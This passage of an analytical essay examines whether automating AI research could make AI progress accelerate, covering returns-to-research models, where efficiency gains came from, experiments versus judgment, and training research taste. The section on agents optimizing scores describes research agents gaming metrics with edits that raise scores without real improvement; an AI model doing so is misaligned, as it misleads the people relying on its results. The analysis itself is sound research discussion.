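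Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic engineers' estimate of how much faster Claude makes them works out at about 9% per point since early 2025, and that estimate is probably too high. The effect is below the 15% threshold but seems to be growing.

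### Forethought's case

Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more confident that progress could accelerate. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, it gives roughly even odds that better software alone would be enough to sustain acceleration. It puts the odds at 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, and considers acceleration even more likely with all three together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that advances in one area of research can make up for diminishing returns in another. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Because that simulation has no people doing software research, it doesn't test whether their judgment would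 be a bottleneck.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) responds to another objection, that AI will run out of good training data. It accepts that progress will get harder once AI can no longer learn from human experts, but argues that this will slow every stage by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, the doublings in the bottom row of the table take 18, 12.7, 9 and 6.4 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

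This reply works for obstacles that delay each step in proportion to its length. Human decisions may be different, because people don't think faster when AI improves. Suppose each doubling also requires two months of decisions that only people can make. The same doublings then take 14, 10.5, 8 and 6.2 months, and they never take less than two, however good AI becomes. Progress eventually stops accelerating, although software whose efficiency doubles every two months still improves 64-fold in a year. To avoid this limit, people would have to make fewer decisions per doubling, so the human share would again have to shrink.

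Forethought also expects people and AI to complement each other, because each is good at what the other does badly. Suppose a company's AI systems could make as much progress without people as its researchers could without modern AI. Forethought estimates that together they might make ten times as much progress as the researchers would alone. This complementarity would make early automation more valuable, even though it makes people a bottleneck later.

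### How good are the data?

Ho and Whitfill (2025) reply in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that nobody knows the returns to research well enough to say whether those returns are above or below 1. Tadepalli lists published central estimates from about 0.8 to 4, and several of the ranges around them include 1.

Part of the problem is measuring research effort. Ho and Whitfill's own estimate for language models counts published papers on language processing, but important ideas came from other fields. Residual connections, which let information skip over layers in today's language models, owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting effort only at leading companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated returns. Correcting other errors could lower them. If progress also depends on computing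 power for experiments, and companies can't quickly get more of it, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates all fall below 1.

The measures of progress are no better, since Tadepalli's four sources for annual efficiency gains differ by a factor of more than ten. This uncertainty affects his results more than anything else in the model. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

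The model may also fail under the conditions people want to use it for. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still works when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so in the model, suddenly adding a huge number of AI researchers produces almost unlimited progress immediately. In reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Tadepalli's version could instead underestimate progress, because it leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any person.

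In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists behind the 15% threshold, call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The models are therefore more useful for working out what an assumption implies than for choosing between assumptions.

Ho and Whitfill want more experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. AI companies could also publish more of their data. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's ratings of its own research cover 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but the company has published only the totals. If it regularly published the ratings for each category, outsiders could see whether the human share is shrinking in work that can't be checked mechanically, or only in work that can.

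## Can more experiments make up for weaker judgment?

Nobody has measured how far automated work can replace human judgment in AI research. But researchers have studied which discoveries produced past gains in AI, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many experiments it takes to match a good guess.

### The argument from incremental progress

Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems, the work humans still do, matters most. It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Its two examples of such insights are the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the years between such insights, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, the pace of research depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments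 and how many it can run at once.

Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Much of it consists of running an existing experiment with different settings. Intuition helps researchers choose which settings to vary, but a program can also search through them. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he argues that it could improve itself without them, though more slowly.

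Kapoor and Narayanan disagree in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They accept that agents can speed up narrow kinds of progress by making one measurable improvement after another, but they don't expect this to produce broad or explosive progress. They also point out that researchers often can't foresee the next obstacle. For example, few people knew how much good practice environments for reinforcement learning would matter until companies began training models to reason at length. A team that only tried to raise its existing scores might never have built these environments.

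They make an exception for efficiency, because anyone can measure whether a system has become faster or cheaper. This exception could be large, because a company that needs half as much computing power to train a given model can use the savings to train a better one. How much the exception covers depends on where efficiency gains come from.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They trained small models with and without each one and compared how much computing power the models needed. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of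 2, and all of them together improved it by less than a factor of 10. According to published estimates, other innovations added less than another factor of 10.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023. They also calculated the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divided computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text.

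| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Smaller innovations combined | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

By this calculation, two innovations produced 88% of the doublings. Mixture-of-experts models, Anthropic's other example of a paradigm shift, made training only about twice as efficient.

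These results support part of Anthropic's argument. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones. Measured efficiency would have kept rising relative to LSTMs even though nobody had discovered anything new. Scaling up did produce much of the progress, but it relied on one very good idea and ever more computing power. A thousand agents running small experiments on a fixed number of chips would not have reproduced that progress.

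The estimate is shaky, however. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of SmolLM3, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude of computing power. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The difference could come from many small innovations or from better data, which the experiments didn't test.

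Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most algorithmic progress. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code designed to improve its test scores. Epoch AI thinks both better data and the growing advantage of a few innovations matter. If Millidge is right, experiments may replace more judgment, because a team can train small models on many datasets and keep the datasets that raise test scores. But data chosen this way may improve a model less at other tasks.

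At the frontier, computing power may matter more than either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes the advances of leading models mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient over the same period.

Whether progress looks like a few large steps or many small ones also depends on the starting point. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware, and 8 to better data, though these are guesses by someone with no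 experience of training language models. Both models are Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the biggest innovation, and no single idea explains the drop in cost.

Small improvements can add up to a large one, but more slowly than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that frontier companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. If the gains multiplied perfectly, 13 improvements of 1.2 times would equal one of 10 times. If each added only 10% when combined with the others, it would take about 24. Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations that should together have made training 21.7 times more efficient than with an LSTM actually made it 7.9 times more efficient. Anthropic is more optimistic. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, its co-founder Tom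 Brown says that such gains "stack" and that Claude will be able to discover them by itself.

### How researchers found the large improvements

A large improvement can come from work on a well-defined problem. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it on translation, which had a standard automatic score. The leading systems at the time processed text one token at a time. The score helped show that the new design worked, but it could not have given the researchers the idea of abandoning that approach.

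Chinchilla scaling is closer to trial and error against a known measure, because the goal was the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended a split that put too much of that power into larger models and too little into more data. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the error came partly from using models that were too small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected it sooner because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. An agent with enough computing power might have found the mistake if it had a reason to doubt the published answer.

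Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters from the NanoGPT speedrun, was a new idea tested against a fixed score. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count it among the contest's deeper contributions. Muon cut training time by 21%, while two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Another contestant cut it by 8% with a pattern borrowed from 2015 computer vision research.

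In all three cases, researchers could score the idea once they had it. The cases differed in how hard the idea was to think of and how many resources it took to test. Three successes are too few to show what usually happens, especially since nobody records the ideas that researchers never tried.

Studies of efficiency also measure progress toward a fixed goal, so they leave out the progress that comes from realizing the goal should change, where judgment may matter most. Training models on people's ratings of their answers helped turn text predictors into useful assistants, and later work enabled them to handle images. Neither change is easy to express as a saving in computing power.

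### How many tests is good judgment worth?

In an example with invented numbers, a team has 100 ideas whose true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 100 is worth about 2.5 on average. The team can adopt the idea that looks best, or test some at random and adopt the one with the highest score. For now, suppose that tests are perfectly accurate.

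If the team's judgment has a correlation of 0.6 with true value, the idea it rates highest is worth 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5, on average. Testing 10 random ideas and keeping the best also gives about 1.5. With a correlation of 0.9, the top-rated idea is worth about 2.3, and the team would have to test 50 random ideas to match that. When tests take few resources and the pool contains good ideas, a team can therefore replace even excellent judgment with a modest number of tests.

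The two methods work better together. If the team uses its 0.6 judgment to choose 10 ideas and tests them all, the best will be worth about 2.3, as much as the best of roughly 60 blind tests. Better judgment therefore still helps a team that runs many experiments, unless the team can test every idea.

Three changes to the assumptions make judgment harder to replace.

**Noisy tests.** Suppose a test score correlates at only 0.8 with true value. It now takes about 20 blind tests to match the 0.6 judgment. Testing all 100 ideas once gives 2.0, which no longer matches the 0.9 judgment.

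Suppose one of 100 ideas is a breakthrough and the rest are worthless. Testing ten at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. If someone can first narrow the field to 20 ideas that include the breakthrough, testing ten of those at random gives a 50% chance.

More experiments can't make up for a missing idea. If the 100 ideas are all variations on an LSTM, testing every one will find the best LSTM but not the Transformer. Generating more ideas of the same kind raises the value of the best one very slowly. The best of 1,000 is worth about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The team would need around 2 million ideas to expect one worth 5.

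Cunningham and Shetty's model describes the last problem as picking apples. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

*share of apples left = λ × e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)*

Here *h* and *a* are the amounts of searching by the person and the robot, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. Suppose the robot works alone and can reach 60% of the apples. It leaves 43% of all the apples when *a* = 3, and still leaves 40% when *a* = 6. A person working alone with *h* = 1 leaves 37%.

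Over about two days, Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time to match GPT-2 by 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements by hand, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in early 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week, though elsewhere in the same note they put it at about a month. Running the agent a second time would add much less. Similarly, extra searching eventually stopped helping on the simpler tasks in MLS-Bench.

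Better models, however, can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, and an idea that a person discovers may create new, easier improvements for agents to find. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of models to bring a burst of progress. If each generation improves the next by more than it was itself improved, the process could keep going without people. Whether that happens depends on how many good ideas are only slightly too hard for today's models to find.

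### What the experiments cost

Experiments now take Anthropic's staff very little time, but they still take computing power. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

How many experiments a budget buys depends on how small they can be. Whitfill and Wu express this as:

*useful experiments = x × research computing ÷ computing for one full-size run*

If a company can learn what it needs only from full-size runs, *x* is 1. If experiments a thousandth of that size are good enough, *x* is 1,000, and a company that could afford 10 full-size runs could do 10,000 small ones instead. But when its main models grow tenfold, it can run only a tenth as many experiments unless its research budget grows too or it learns to extrapolate from still smaller trials.

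Smaller experiments are usually less reliable. Returning to the invented numbers, suppose that the same budget buys any one of these options, each with a new idea for every test:

| Experiments | Correlation between score and true value | Average value of the idea chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 large | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 100 medium | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 small | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Medium-sized experiments are the best choice here, but with other correlations the large or small ones would be. Choosing a size therefore requires judging how far to trust each one. Most agents in MLS-Bench got worse results when they had to make this choice themselves.

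Small experiments have misled human researchers too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 methods for adjusting a model's parameters, including AdamW, the usual choice. Many of the speedups that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW disappeared when every method had well-chosen settings. The best alternatives still trained models faster than AdamW, but their speedup shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that the methods Lion and Signum could beat AdamW on small models but not on larger ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

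A large trial will expose that kind of mistake. The opposite mistake, giving up on a good idea because it fails on a small model, is harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the regular relationship between computing power and loss extends down to tiny models if researchers keep the data fixed and tune the settings carefully. Large models are also less sensitive to their settings, which makes the final scale-up easier. Some misleading results may therefore come from careless experiments, and agents could help by patiently tuning each one. But small errors still grow when researchers extrapolate to larger models, and this method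 doesn't cover changes to the data, which may have produced much of the progress.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether computing power would limit automated research. Companies with few chips show that good ideas can make up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with great research taste for inventing methods that others later used, and suggests that scarcity encourages such companies to take risks on ideas that could save computing power. A failed attempt costs more at a company whose training runs are many times larger. But companies with fewer chips are at a disadvantage in testing whether an idea works at scale, so good judgment doesn't fully replace experiments either.

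Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures. Some of the easier gains are limited. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of searching can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Agents could therefore speed up progress for a while, until they use up the improvements that are easy to test. Further progress would then depend more on ideas that are too expensive for a company to test by the thousand.

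## Can research judgment be trained?

Agents can't test every idea, so somebody has to judge which ones are worth testing. Machines could take over this work in two ways. People could find a score for a problem that lacks one, which would turn it into a fixed-score task. Or they could train models on the record of past research until the models can judge ideas well enough.

### How speech and image recognition got a score

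In the mid-1980s the purpose of speech recognition was clear, but funders had no reliable way to tell whether it was improving. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, describes a "funding winter" in which governments and companies hesitated to pay for AI research because researchers had often promised too much. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the US defense research agency, thought stricter evaluation would solve this. He enlisted a government standards institute to build shared collections of recordings, and judged his program by how well systems recognized the speech in them.

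In what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method, every team gets the same training data and goal, and a neutral referee scores their systems on unseen test data. Researchers disliked it at first, but according to the computational linguist Kenneth Church, those who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They were running the propose-and-score loop by hand. By Liberman's account, most of the progress came from many small improvements, and error rates fell by a steady percentage each year.

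ImageNet later did much the same for image recognition. Its creators took categories from a database of English nouns, collected pictures from search engines and the photo site Flickr, and paid about 49,000 online workers to confirm what the pictures showed. In the best-known contest based on it, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. Of these, 118 were dog breeds and only three were kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). There were so many dog breeds because researchers at the time wanted to work on telling many similar categories apart.

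Wayne judged that his field lacked trustworthy measurement, and ImageNet's creators judged which difficulty was worth years of other people's work, without a score to guide them. *Datasets* attributes such choices to an intuitive sense of a field's technical challenges. The choices also had side effects that scores didn't reveal. In TIMIT, an early speech collection from Wayne's program, 92% of the 630 speakers were white and 70% were men, and early speech recognition worked less well for some groups than for others.

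Wayne turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one for a whole field, as Simon's architect did for one house, and thousands of researchers worked on it for decades. Structuring a problem this way takes some human judgment, but perhaps very little relative to the progress that follows. It works best when people agree on what counts as success, as they do about the correct transcript of a sentence.

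### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned one kind of research judgment into a common task. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. A model reads descriptions of both ideas, but not their results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

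Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no extra training.

On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance. The difference was only seven pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, far less than researchers spend considering a project they might start. Still, the experts' low score is a reason not to assume that people judge ideas well before seeing results.

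The ideas in these tests were new to the model, but researchers had already thought them good enough to publish or to compare with their own. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried 33 pairs that each included an unpublished idea researchers had only just carried out. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

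The system might also have learned shortcuts, such as preferring the newer or more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues checked for these and for 289 other possible shortcuts that a language model suggested. Accuracy held up in most of the checks, though this doesn't rule out shortcuts altogether. The system also couldn't give useful reasons. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%.

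Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had more success with explanations. Their small model reached 71% when it gave reasons and 77% when it didn't. They used public leaderboards, and the model predicted the winner on one benchmark at a time. The ideas in their main test weren't in the training data but came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test was less like predicting the future than Wen's.

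### Predicting what other researchers will value

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of experimental results. They took 2.1 million papers, paired those from the same field and period, and trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had far more citations.

| Study | What the model predicts | Training pairs | Accuracy after training | General model for comparison | Were the test ideas new? |
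|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which idea wins on most benchmarks | 6,000 | 77.0% | GPT-4.1: 51.9% | Yes, at least one in each pair |
| Mule and colleagues | Which idea wins on one benchmark | 10,619 | 77.1% | GPT-5: 61.1% | Not in the training data, but from the same years |
| Tong and colleagues | Which paper has more citations | 720,341 | 82.7% | GPT-5.4: 81.6% | No, but accuracy was 83.1% on papers from 2025 |

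Some of the improvement from training in Wen's and Tong's studies may come from models learning to answer consistently. Both teams showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea both times. Random answers would therefore score 25%, not 50%. One of Tong's smallest models began at 5.3%, far worse than random, and reached 61.9%.

Tong's trained model barely beat GPT-5.4 overall and did worse on computer science papers. GPT-5.4 had no special training for the task, so general models may be acquiring this skill anyway. Tong's model also predicted with 88.5% accuracy which papers reviewers at an AI conference had scored higher. Its improvement persisted when the researchers compared papers linked to the same faculty member, so it had evidently learned more than the names of famous laboratories.

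But citations measure what other researchers use and discuss, which isn't the same as what is true or important. In one example, the model preferred a paper on training algorithms to one on synthetic data because algorithms stay relevant longer in a fast-moving field. That is a sensible way to predict popularity, but a company might profit more from an idea that everyone else had overlooked. Reviews have a similar weakness as a standard. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with experts' reviews, those written by models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

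Neither results nor citations show what a team should do next. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested this choice more directly in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent paper and two possible next projects, one that the paper's authors had recommended and one adapted from a similar paper. Across 80 pairs, the models chose the recommended project regardless of which option came first between 45% and 67.5% of the time.

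A program that picked the option worded more like the paper would have scored 80%. But there is no right answer, because the authors' suggestion may not be the better project. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative. Those alternatives may have merits the authors missed, or the models may share a bias. A shared bias could lead companies to neglect the same questions even if they rely on different models.

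### Learning from past experiments

Researchers learn from failed experiments too, but published papers leave most of them out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments, including failures, that had taken 171,862 GPU-hours. Each experiment changed how a model was trained or run. The team put records of earlier experiments in a language model's prompt, without training it, and asked it to predict how much the change in each new experiment would help.

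A score of 1 means the predicted ranking matched the real one perfectly, and 0 means the two were unrelated. Across five settings, the average score rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with records from the same setting. In the invented example of 100 ideas, judgment that scores 0.51 is worth about 6 blind tests, and judgment that scores 0.77 is worth about 24.

Records from other training setups also helped. On their own, they raised the average across five setups from 0.63 to 0.73. The language model could also account for differences between setups. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model had predicted this even without records.

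In one setting, the weakest of 13 language models did better with records of experiments than the strongest did without them, and asking a model to reason for longer helped little. This fits Simon's view that people handle ill-structured problems by drawing on a large store of knowledge. The result also suggests that AI companies, which have private records of far more experiments, could train better judges than academics can. But the pretraining experiments all used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so they don't show whether a language model could predict which ideas work at large scale.

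Judgment of this kind already saves agents some time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which of an agent's proposals to run. The agent then needed about 15 hours to match the result it otherwise reached in 24, though it was still working toward a fixed score.

### What happened to highly rated ideas

Predictions are easy to check when somebody has already done the experiments. For new ideas, researchers often ask experts or language models for a rating instead. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how reliable these ratings are. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, without saying whether a person or a language model had written it. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came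 from then reviewed the results.

The table compares these reviews with the ratings that experts had given the same ideas on paper, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

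The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell much more once somebody did. That larger drop is statistically significant. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the method would work and said they would be excited if it did. They rarely examined the experimental design. The AI ideas also tended to include impractical plans, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers. The researchers replaced these with automatic ratings, but leaving out the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusions.

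The size of the gap may not apply to today's agents, because an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the AI ideas, and all the ideas were about prompting language models. The problem with ratings is more general, since early ratings were mostly weak predictors of later ones for both human and AI ideas. A model that learned to produce ideas experts like on paper could become very persuasive without becoming a better researcher.

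This matters for the second half of Tong's study, which used the citation predictor as the reward for training another model to propose ideas. Three language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. Given Si's results, the language models' choices are weak evidence that the ideas would work.

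### When agents optimize the score

The obvious way to train research judgment is to reward ideas for how well they work when tested. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. In a search guided by these scores, Claude raised a small model's math accuracy from 48% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result in a Stanford class that had the same assignment. On a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took only 2.1 minutes.

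They then used the scores to train a model to produce better ideas. The training improved its average idea but not its best one. The model had learned to propose a few simple changes that were easy to carry out.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it optimizes for the average result. Suppose one kind of idea always improves a program by 1%, while another improves it by 8% one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. The safe kind has the higher average (1% against 0.8%), so training favors it. But a team that can try 50 different ideas of the risky kind has a 99% chance of finding at least one that gives 8%. Researchers need only a few successes, so training on the average develops the wrong kind of taste. Rewarding the best idea in a batch, or rewarding variety, might avoid this. Variety also helped the agents in the weak-to-strong study.

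A score can also stop tracking what researchers want once people aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents that settle on a narrow set of edits because those edits reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system hasn't improved. A trained judge has the same weakness, so it may be right about 77% of ordinary ideas and still be wrong about most of the ideas that an agent has refined to get a high score from it.

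When a score goes wrong, people can replace it or check a sample of results another way, but someone has to notice the problem first. How much human work this takes depends on whether a score stays useful for years or only days once agents start optimizing for it.

### Slow feedback and few examples

Si's 43 completed projects took about 4,400 hours of expert work, while Tong's 720,341 citation pairs required no new research. The easiest labels to collect are therefore the least direct. Even citations take years to accumulate, and some important papers receive few at first.

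Important choices are also rare. A company that makes 20 major decisions about research direction each year would have only 100 examples after five years, and it would not know how the rejected projects would have turned out. The datasets of paired ideas include both outcomes because somebody had tried both ideas. A company could get better data by funding a random sample of the projects it would normally reject, but few would want to do this with their most expensive projects. Smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run tomorrow, could supply far more training data, but it is unknown whether skill at small decisions carries over to large ones.

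Forethought agrees that companies have much less data showing good research taste than they have code. It suggests recording researchers' screens or building practice environments for many kinds of research task. Recordings would capture decisions that never appear in a paper, but they would also capture researchers' mistakes.

New methods are also harder for models to judge. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs, but they would have almost nothing to learn from about a method that an AI system invented last week. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Wen's results may show this effect. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised GPT-4.1 to 77% but raised GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, only to 54%. GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model, so out-of-date knowledge is only one possible reason for the gap.

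Forethought expects the tax to slow progress but not stop it, as with other shortages of data. AI systems could write their own training material about a new method, and better learning techniques would eventually let them master it from few examples. Until then, a company might avoid promising methods because its agents understand the old ones better.

### Is taste one more skill?

People who think research judgment can be trained can point to how little data it took to improve it. Training on a few thousand examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 50% to 77%, and Tong's models kept improving with more data and larger size. Anthropic notes that models once failed to explain jokes or work out what another person believes, and later became good at both. On its next-step test, successive models made better research decisions. The human standard may not be very high, if experts do no better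 than chance on some of these predictions. A model can also learn from more experiments than any researcher could run in a lifetime.

But nearly all these tests begin after someone has written down the options and usually the goal. Wayne saw that speech research needed a different kind of evaluation, an option nobody had listed. People may learn to notice such things by working on a project for years, including the months when nothing works, and much of that experience never becomes labeled data. If the goal itself is in question, there is also no agreed result to train on. Anthropic allows that the judgment separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data, and might require a new kind of model.

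The evidence supports the first view for one part of judgment, predicting which of several proposed changes will improve a known measure. Models do this well enough to reduce the number of experiments needed, and better records should improve their predictions. There is hardly any evidence either way on choosing the goal, because Trehan and Chopra's small test measures agreement with authors who may be wrong.

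AI systems might also be able to acquire for themselves the experience that nobody has written down. In one of Wang's settings, 320 past experiments raised the accuracy of a model's rankings from 0.62 to 0.90. If AI systems can learn unfamiliar methods as readily, a company could get the missing experience by running experiments, and the main obstacle would be computing power. But the 320 experiments varied a familiar kind of language model and had a metric from the start. A new method is harder when nobody yet knows what to measure.

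## Has automation sped up AI progress so far?

Companies have now automated enough of their research to allow a rough test of the bottleneck argument. If human judgment limits AI progress, the output of code and experiments should grow much faster than progress does. This has happened at Anthropic, where code per engineer has grown more than 45-fold since 2024, while the company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. But other bottlenecks would produce the same kind of gap, and some of the gap may come from how companies count code and measure progress.

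### Code, agents and experiments

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported over 90% for September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The amount of code per engineer barely changed from 2021 to 2024 and then rose steeply.

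| Period | Code merged per engineer (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 45 |

The last figure comes from the filing and may count code differently from the others, so the third-quarter jump warrants some caution. Anthropic had already said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and ignores quality.

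Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, a figure that Campbell (2026) reported to a wider audience in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and weighted by staff time, describes who does the work, not how much faster research went. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude was also doing large parts of most of the remaining work, so the true effect could be much larger.

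In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure counts only how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a dead end add as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. Use is also uneven. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

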